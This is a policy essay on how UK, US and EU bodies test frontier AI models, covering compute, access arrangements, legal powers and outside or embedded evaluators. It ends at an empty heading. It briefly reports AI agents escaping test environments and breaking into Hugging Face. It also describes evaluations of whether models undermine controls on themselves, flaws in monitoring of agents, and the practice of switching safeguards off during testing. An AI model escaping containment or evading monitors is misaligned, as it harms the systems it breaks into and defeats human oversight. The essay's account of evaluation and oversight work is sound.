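# Public computing power and in-house technical capacity for governments' own tests of frontier AI

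## What a government needs in order to test an AI model

Public bodies in the UK and the US test the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. The European Union has given itself legal powers to do the same. Most of these models belong to a handful of companies, which also run the servers that host them, so a public tester usually tests a model on the company's equipment and on the company's terms. How much this matters depends on what the test requires. A computer-security exercise is a useful example because nearly every part of it could come from more than one supplier.

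### One test, step by step

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that in these exercises an AI agent has to find a "flag", a short string of characters, in a target computer system. The agent is a model plus a scaffold, which consists of tools, a procedure for prompting the model, and code for handling errors.

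A run begins when the evaluation software sends the model its task as text. The text might give the address of the target machine, explain what a flag looks like and list the available tools. AISI uses its own framework for this, Inspect, which anyone may download. Tasks can come from the tester, a contractor, a public collection or the model's developer. A tester has good reason to write its own tasks and keep them secret, because if a task was in the model's training data, the model may simply reproduce the answer.

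The text then goes to wherever the model is running. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and running it means passing the text through those numbers on specialised chips. A model is open-weight if anyone may download the file. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and outsiders use the model through API access, which means sending requests through an interface (the API) to servers that someone else runs. Training compute is the computation that produced the weights, and inference compute is the computation used each time the model runs. Testing mostly uses inference compute, so a government can test a model that it could never have afforded to train. If it wants to run the model itself, though, it needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Those chips may belong to the developer, a commercial cloud provider or the state. Public compute is computing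 power that government pays for and allocates by public rules.

The model can act on the target only by writing text that requests a tool, such as a command that scans the target for open ports. The evaluation software runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent can act without reaching outside systems, and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then writes its next request. This continues until the agent submits a flag, stops trying or uses up its token budget, the most text that the tester lets it read and write in one attempt (a token is a fragment of a word).

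The sandbox can run on the tester's own machines even when the model runs on another continent, because the two exchange only text. Whoever runs the model receives all of that text. A developer that logs it would have a record of any secret tasks, so AISI wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests.

A few lines of code can grade a captured flag by checking whether the string matches. Open-ended answers are harder to grade, so AISI has a second language model mark them against a rubric that domain experts wrote, and checks the marks against scores from human experts. The second model also has weights that must run on a server. If it is a company's closed model, the government again depends on a private supplier to grade the answers, possibly the company whose model is being tested. A correct final answer also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In Associated Press' *Staff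 at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, gives the example that an agent can book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, which only someone who examines all the steps will find. So a tester also needs the full record of the run, and people or software that can read it.

An agent that fails a test may lack the skill, but the prompt may also have been poor, or the model may have refused because its developer trained it to turn down requests that look like hacking. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. AISI's methods are better prompts, different settings (such as how random the model's output is), a richer scaffold, fine-tuning (further training on the kind of task being tested), and ways around the safeguards. A tester can rewrite prompts and scaffolds over almost any connection to the model, but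 needs the weights or the developer's help to fine-tune it or switch off its safeguards. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a well-motivated attacker would. A tester can also overestimate a model, and will do so by tuning prompts on the same tasks that are later scored, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

All of this takes staff, though a capture-the-flag exercise is among the less labour-intensive tests. AISI planned its work in tiers. Automated checks take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality control and a report. If they turn up something worrying, specialists spend another week or two on custom elicitation and new attacks on the safeguards. The deepest tier, which involves full expert probing and sometimes trials of how much the model helps human volunteers, can last several weeks. Because the model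 often arrives close to its release date, AISI designs and approves its experiments, and drafts the form of the report, beforehand. Some staff may come from outside government. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, the UK government said it looked forward to secondments from AI companies.

### Four ways to reach the model

A tester can use much the same tasks, sandbox and software from one test to the next, but its access to the model varies far more. Four access arrangements are common.

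With an open-weight model, the tester can download the file and run it on its own machines. It needs no permission beyond the licence, the developer does not see the test, and the tester can fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards. The file also stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat the test on an identical model a year later. The US testing centre, CAISSI, has examined at least two Chinese open-weight models. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released on June 16. A tester short of chips can also test an open-weight model without public machines, by renting a cloud server or paying for an API to the model, but it then depends on a company again, though not necessarily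 the developer.

A government can test a closed model that is already on sale through a paid API, on roughly the same terms as any other customer. It can choose when to test and need not identify itself. The model comes with its safeguards on, which suits a test of the safeguards but makes a test of ability harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that can't do it. The developer runs the servers, sets the limits on use, can replace the model with a newer version and can close the account. By then the public has the model too, so the results come too late to inform the decision to release it.

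That is the attraction of the third arrangement, in which the developer lets the tester use an unreleased model on the developer's servers, sometimes with safeguards reduced or off. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It reported more than 40 evaluations to date, some of them on unreleased models, and said that developers frequently supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. AISI is more specific about what a tester needs: a "helpful only" version of the model, without the training to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version the public will get; the ability to turn safeguards on and off; fine-tuning through the API; and regular technical talks with the developer's staff, including the results of the company's internal tests so that AISI can calibrate its own.

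No customer gets this kind of access. It also depends more on the developer's goodwill than any other arrangement, because the developer picks the version and decides when testing starts and whether to cut it short. AISI lost its early access for 17 days in September and October 2026. The tester also has to trust the company that the model behind the interface is the one it will sell, or close enough to it. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models to gain time, and it says that how similar a proxy must be is an open scientific question.

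In the last arrangement, the developer gives the tester the closed weights, and the tester runs them on machines it controls. The tester would have the same privacy and freedom as with an open-weight model, but could test a model at the frontier. Everything on AISI's list can be done without the weights leaving the company. The US agreements support testing in classified environments, which could mean running the weights on a government machine or using a company's service inside a secure cloud. A tester that received the weights would need enough of the right hardware and engineers who can make the model run as well as it does for its developer. It would also have to protect the weights from theft, because they would be very valuable to a thief.

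### The three public bodies

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the UK government announced in April 2023 and turned into a permanent institute that November. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025. Its founding paper states that the institute is "not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. The paper also promised it priority access to the state's AI computers and acknowledged that its research would depend on access to AI companies' systems, which the companies had pledged to give. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI still has no legal power to compel them. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of the risks at the end of November 2026, he asked companies to be transparent and offered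 them AISI's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

That may change. A House of Commons committee has listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards, and Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the rules. The government instead tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on October 19, 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that detailed rules and a consultation with industry will come later. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their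 platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Those powers would belong to the government, and giving them to AISI would be hard to reconcile with its founding promise.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, after a 2023 executive order. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It received its present name in 2026, the year President Trump told the United Nations that official US documents would call AI "super intelligence".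 Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally required to heed its findings. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As of November it had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House.

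The AI Office, which the European Commission created in early 2024 within its department for digital policy, has the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Through it, the Commission can require providers that sell in the EU to hand over documents, evaluate their models under Article 92 of the Act and, since August 2026, fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

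The legal right to test a model is separate from the means to test it, however. The AI Office could order a company to give it access to a model and still have to run the whole test on that company's servers. AISI can run an open-weight model on a public supercomputer without asking the developer, but it cannot require access to a closed one. Even a tester that owned all the computers it used might rely on the developer to explain how to get the best performance from the model. Which parts of a test must a public body own for its findings not to depend on the developer?

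## The case for testing capacity that the state owns

The most ambitious answer is that government should own nearly all of the testing capacity, including the tests, the team that runs them and the computers. Supporters of this view don't want ministers to learn what a model can do from the company that sells it. The argument only later came to include computers, and some of its best-known advocates hardly mention them.

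### How the argument developed

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI systems themselves. Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, now one of the companies whose models governments test. They argued that facial recognition, deepfakes and other technologies kept catching governments off guard even after a decade or more of open research, and that convening experts each time was too slow. As one example of a better approach, they cited a 2019 NIST study that evaluated more than a hundred facial-recognition systems and found significant differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. They wanted governments to run audits like this continuously, because companies keep updating their products.

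Whittlestone and Clark wanted government to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure ("aggregated datasets, search tools, indexes"), though universities and companies could do part of the work. They expected this arrangement to produce results that fit policy decisions better. Government would also gain technically skilled staff who could advise other departments, and tools it could reuse for new questions without going back to a third party. They predicted that if governments did nothing, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served its own commercial interests, and lawmakers would respond to unpleasant surprises with hurried and badly informed laws.

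Computing power entered the British debate through the Future of Compute Review, which an independent panel carried out for the government. In evidence that Cambridge's repository lists as *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts asked for more computing power for academics, partly so that academics could scrutinise commercial research. The group also wanted the government to be better informed about potential harms, but proposed doing this by monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. The panel's final report, *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (March 2023), recommended an AI Research Resource for academic and commercial AI developers, according to DIGIT.

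In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) welcomed the new resource but doubted that it was the best way to get frontier models scrutinised. They wrote that access to models companies had already trained might do that "more directly", so the resource should offer API access as well as chips. Whittlestone had helped to make the case for state measurement, but before AISI existed she and her co-authors had also raised one of the main doubts about buying machines for it.

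In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter she wrote as science secretary, Donelan (2023) said AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. The institute was also promised priority on the state's AI computers, which would give it both the job of testing AI and the computing power to do it. The government's later Compute Roadmap includes an allocation for AISI, according to the trade body techUK.

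The fullest account of what public compute is for is *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI. It draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries. The programmes it examined aimed to support scientific research, open AI research to people outside large companies, help domestic firms, build up strategic industries such as chipmaking, and give the public a share in the gains from AI. Davies and Vipra do not list government testing of frontier models among these aims. The closest they come is a concern that companies' priorities may leave AI safety research neglected, and that researchers who move to companies for the computing power leave fewer people able to make independent assessments.

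They sort public provision into four types: general-purpose state supercomputers, state machines built for AI (such as Britain's Isambard-AI), networks of smaller regional centres, and vouchers or subsidies for commercial cloud services. They list safety research as a strength only of the machines built for AI. Vouchers give public bodies less control over the infrastructure and may subsidise the companies that already dominate. Buying machines only partly avoids that problem, because a few suppliers, above all Nvidia, dominate the chip market.

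In the United States, the argument has been more about national security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued in 2026 that "readiness requires state capacity" and that CAISSI should supply it, with a much larger budget and an expert team. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that research centres under government contract check the government's classified assessments of frontier models. Neither proposal centres on a large state-owned computer.

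### The comparison with crash tests

In November 2026 the Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls, analyses the data, shares the results with the public and sets national safety standards. AI companies, by contrast, have largely policed themselves. They have promoted the work of outside evaluation firms, but they can limit those firms' access or choose to do without their evaluations.

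Car safety testing is a useful comparison because it shows that state testing of a commercial product is not unusual. The road safety agency has its own equipment and its own people to interpret the results, so it doesn't have to rely on a carmaker's claims about how a car performs.

The comparison with car testing works well only for open-weight AI models, which a tester can keep. A regulator can buy any car on the market, wreck it or take it apart, and buy another to check the result. A customer who pays for a closed model gets only the use of it, and building a better laboratory doesn't change that.

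The comparison with crash tests also fits what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 better than what government testers now want. In a footnote, they limited their scheme to commercially available systems and to the information "a standard customer could expect to get", and said they were not asking for privileged access. AISI and CAISI want unreleased models with the safeguards off, which no customer can buy. Crash-testing a car already on sale can still protect later buyers, but a model that can break into computer networks could start doing damage the day it is released.

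Another difference is that driving a car into a wall resembles a real accident, whereas AI benchmarks "often fail to capture important AI capabilities", according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI. A government would still face this problem if it owned the laboratory.

### A company that hosts a test can see, shape or end it

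*Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), the Centre for the Governance of AI's evidence to the British panel, recommended that developers keep models with serious potential for misuse behind APIs, because whoever hosts a model can monitor how people use it and block some uses. This control is a problem for government testers who use the API, because the host can read their tasks, restrict the answers or cut the session short.

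The other premise is that the company has a commercial interest in the result. If both premises are true, the tester can't rule out that a reassuring result was due to something the company did. The company need not have cheated, since a filter that someone forgot to switch off could make a model look less capable than it is. It takes even less to end a test, as AISI's loss of early access in autumn 2026 showed.

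To test a model without relying on the developer to host it, a government needs the weights and a machine that the developer doesn't control. It could rent the machine, but Heim and Anderljung point out that many leading AI developers are also leading cloud providers, so the government may be renting from the company under test or one of its rivals. This gives the government some reason to own the hardware. The strongest objection is that a government can't run a closed model on any machine without a right to the weights, and a state with that right could probably also dictate the terms on which the company hosts the test.

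### Secret tests stay secret only on the tester's own systems

A developer that hosts a test receives the tasks and could train its next model on them. AISI wants a guarantee against logging, but a tester can't check from outside whether the developer keeps it. If so, secret tests should run only on systems that the tester controls.

Some tests are also secret by law. A US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. Models that reach a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers to give it access to them for up to 30 days before their first release to selected "trusted partners". A developer that knew the tasks could, in principle, train a model to score just below the threshold.

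Classified testing has the strictest hardware requirements, because it can't be done on an ordinary rented server. But the government need not run the building itself. Liu suggests using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do research for government agencies under long-standing agreements. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. A secure facility doesn't protect the test tasks if the model stays on the company's servers, so here too the government needs the weights, or at least a copy of the model running inside the facility.

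Liu also raises the strongest objection, that secrecy hides the tester's mistakes too. Under EO 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch an error.

### A state that cannot run tests cannot judge those it is shown

Companies keep much of what they know about their models secret for competitive reasons. IFP says briefings to policymakers are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Even full and honest results would be hard for an official to assess without knowing how such tests go wrong. Someone who has never run a test is unlikely to know to ask whether a model solved a problem by brute force, for example, or failed it because the question was faulty. IFP notes that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to find out.

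Government could borrow researchers who can evaluate frontier systems, but Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most of them work for the laboratories that build those systems, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Whittlestone and Clark wanted measurement done inside government partly to train a public workforce with these skills.

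Of the four arguments, this one depends least on the state owning machines. Staff can learn to test using open-weight models, rented servers and paid APIs. In IFP's own costing for CAISSI, computing is only 8% of the amount for staff and overheads. Buying computers also wouldn't produce the expertise. Davies and Vipra found that government teams don't always have the software skills to use large numbers of AI chips, and that many governments rely for training on the companies that sell the hardware.

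The strongest objection comes from medicine, where drug companies conduct the clinical trials and the regulator sets the framework for them. Hatheway cites this arrangement as an example for AI to follow.

### Standing capacity allows a quick answer in a crisis

IFP's case begins with the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought a jump in AI models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. IFP writes that the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, CISA, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattack, still had no access to Mythos.

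The argument assumes that jumps like this will happen again with little notice, and that a government can't recruit specialists, write good tests and secure computers in a few days. Whittlestone and Clark accepted that an ad hoc group of experts is sometimes the best source of information after a run of rapid changes. But they argued that without continuous monitoring, a government might not notice the developments it should ask the experts about.

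Speed depends mainly on having people, tests that are ready to run, and computers that are free when needed. Experts told Davies and Vipra that AI projects often need computing power on demand and can't wait through a bidding process for time on a large shared machine. A government could meet that need with its own computer or with a contract that reserves capacity on someone else's. A government that owns its computer risks having the wrong kind of hardware. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer, for example, is poorly suited to AI research because it is built entirely from general-purpose processors.

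Governments could also avoid surprise by making companies tell them what they have. *The Closing Window* recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and incidents, with legal protection for whistleblowers, so that officials hear about a dangerous model before its release. IFP's own example provides the strongest objection to relying on standing capacity, because CISA lacked access to Mythos and a government computer would not have provided it.

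## The case for access rights and outside evaluators

Many people who want better testing of frontier AI think computing power should be a low priority for governments. Some want a law requiring developers to give official testers access to their models. Others want government to set the requirements and leave most of the testing to specialist organisations.

### A legal right to the model

The argument for legislating access rights before building public computing power is that a government can buy or rent chips, but only the developer can provide a closed model. A government with a legal right to test the model could use the developer's servers, a rented cloud or its own supercomputer, whichever suited the test.

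The EU has gone furthest towards such a right. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model. The first is to check whether the provider (the company that supplies the model) is complying with the AI Act, if the information requested under Article 91 isn't enough. The second, which applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, is to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

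The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", but not weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on July 20, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission may ask for everything the provider's own employees can access, and more. The regulation leaves open whether "access to model weights" requires the company to hand over a copy.

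Several provisions address ways a developer could spoil a test that it hosts. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging, while AISI can only request this, and neither can easily check that it has been done. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and volume of responses, so that a slow connection doesn't cut the test short. This second power weakens the case for public hardware, because it in effect lets the Commission make the developer supply the computing power for tests of its own models.

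The Commission can appoint independent experts from the scientific panel, a standing list or an open call to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, with reasons.

A company that refuses access risks a fine under the Act based on its turnover. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, if it finds that the provider appears to have broken the Act.

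### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

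On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. During a test in July, some of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission always starts with a request for information and that investigations could follow. The Commission had still not announced an evaluation under Article 92.

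The Commission may not have been able to test those models before their release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, so some experts think it doesn't cover the incidents. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that although the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reads the powers even more broadly, as allowing evaluation before release. Under the narrower readings, the Commission can demand access to a model only after it has been released or has already caused trouble.

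### Voluntary testing in the US and the UK

American and British testers have the opposite problem. They often see models before release but have no right to. On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework for the cyberattack tests that President Trump's June executive order called for. Developers can decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had not released the framework, named the measures it will use or said when companies will start.

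Access to a model for testing does not guarantee that anyone will act on the results. Transformer reports that CAISSI (then CAISI) seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government used export controls to force it offline, and that its evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

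The UK's agreements are also voluntary, and AISI's loss of early access this autumn showed how little protection they give. Yet AISI has found multiple weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic list in the documents they publish with their models, which is more than the EU can yet show from its legal right. The comparison is a little unfair, because the EU's powers are only months old and the companies decide what goes into those documents. But it suggests that a skilled team with voluntary access can achieve more than a regulator that has not used its legal right.

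### Leaving the tests to specialists

Others accept that the government needs test results but doubt that it should produce them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a profession of private auditors, some of them non-profit, who would use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. They want to avoid both companies "grading their own homework" and relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. Private organisations don't have to hire through the civil service, and if one falls behind, a client can switch to another.

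There is also a political argument for outside evaluators, because a public tester may be independent of the companies but still vulnerable to interference from its own government. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the American centre. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who are free from both commercial and political influence. Several of the paper's many authors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which already evaluate models, so the proposal would create more work for their own field. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely who would check the auditors.

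What the developer allows limits how good an outside test can be. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to test it. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. "White-box" access is full access to the internals, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

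They combine these into three access levels, which they believe match the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The code doesn't explain what those standards mean in practice.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
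| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | Releases with a significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Step-changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the test | "More innovative" processes |

More access should lead to fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms, because evaluators can repeat tests and find out why a model failed. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The risks fall mostly on the developer. An evaluator could work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, leak a way around its safeguards, or carry know-how from one company to another. The developer would also have to find staff to supervise the work.

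Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, partly by letting evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools through an API without giving them the weights. If this works well, even quite deep testing would not need a public machine, but it would still depend on trusting the company's servers.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. AAL-1, the best of current practice, is their baseline for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. An AAL-2 audit uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the conclusions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally,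 so an audit today can make it harder for a company to mislead the auditor but can't rule out that it has.

The paper also covers how a company protects its weights, uses unreleased models internally and makes decisions about safety. No test of a model would reveal these things, so a government supercomputer would not help to assess them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo wants "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company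 with the same access as employees.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this in September 2026. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says the standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

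OpenAI had already run a small trial from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. The researchers found several weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

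On November 16 OpenAI announced a larger programme with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI says the evaluators can see some of the material its researchers see, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

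That is far more than a customer or a pre-release tester usually sees, but less than an employee sees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

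The terms for publication have improved since the summer. Apollo can tell readers how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. They do fall short, at least in this first phase. Still, evaluators with even this limited access may find problems that a government would never see by running the finished model on its own machines.

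### The reply from supporters of state capacity

Supporters of state testing have a good answer to the first view: a right of access is weak if nobody can use it. Under the Commission's own regulation, each decision to demand access has to specify the technical means, components and conditions, so someone at the AI Office has to know beforehand what a good test of that model would require. If an official asks for an API when the test needs fine-tuning, the company can comply by providing only the API. Virkkunen's officials are also trying to piece together the recent incidents with information from companies that, she says, sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office is hiring contractors to help with testing, but it has to write their instructions and judge their work.

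They respond to the second view by arguing that anyone who buys a test must be able to check it, just as officials must be able to judge the results that companies show them. A government therefore needs people who can read the test records and repeat part of the work on the same version of the model.

Advocates of auditing can partly answer that other industries manage without the government repeating every test. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. But it would need experienced evaluators of its own, and would compete for them with the auditors and the AI companies.

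State institutes are already writing guidance for outside evaluators. AISI (2026) reports that the international network it belongs to has completed its first best-practice guide, meant to support third-party evaluators. Such a guide would be hard to write without having run evaluations.

The reply is convincing about the need for staff, but much less so about the need for state-owned computers. A few experienced people with the right to inspect the test records and rerun a sample of the tests could catch a good deal of poor testing, and the state would not have to own the computers they used.

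### Which positions fit together

Access rights and outside evaluators work well together. Article 92 already combines the two by letting the Commission demand access and appoint experts to use it. Virkkunen also says the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. A government could run this system with a small technical staff and no supercomputer. Access rights are just as useful for state testing, which needs them for any closed model whose developer objects.

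Outside evaluators can also work alongside a state testing team without any legal right of access, as is roughly the case in the US and the UK. Both then depend on developers' goodwill, so a government could lose both sources of evidence at once. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that its sponsors have not introduced, would change this by having CAISSI license and oversee independent model auditors. According to Transformer, frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

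All three views are compatible if each gives up its strongest claim. The law could guarantee access, outside evaluators could do most of the testing inside companies, and a public team could check samples of that work and keep the tests that have to stay secret. There would still be an argument about money, because a government may be able to afford twenty more evaluators or another block of chips, but not both.

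It is inconsistent to say that a company with a stake in a test's result should not control the test, but to accept evaluators whom the company chooses, pays and supervises, as Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture largely allows. It is also inconsistent to say that government should judge the quality of outside tests but doesn't need anyone who knows how to run one.

The EU may soon have to work out how embedded evaluators fit with its own powers. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on what access these evaluators should have, what they may publish and who could grade them (the AI Office is one possibility). The Commission and AI companies are likely to want the same specialists. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire now have agreements with OpenAI, and the Commission would have to take those agreements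 into account before appointing any of the four to test a model on its behalf.

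## What can be tested without the developer's help

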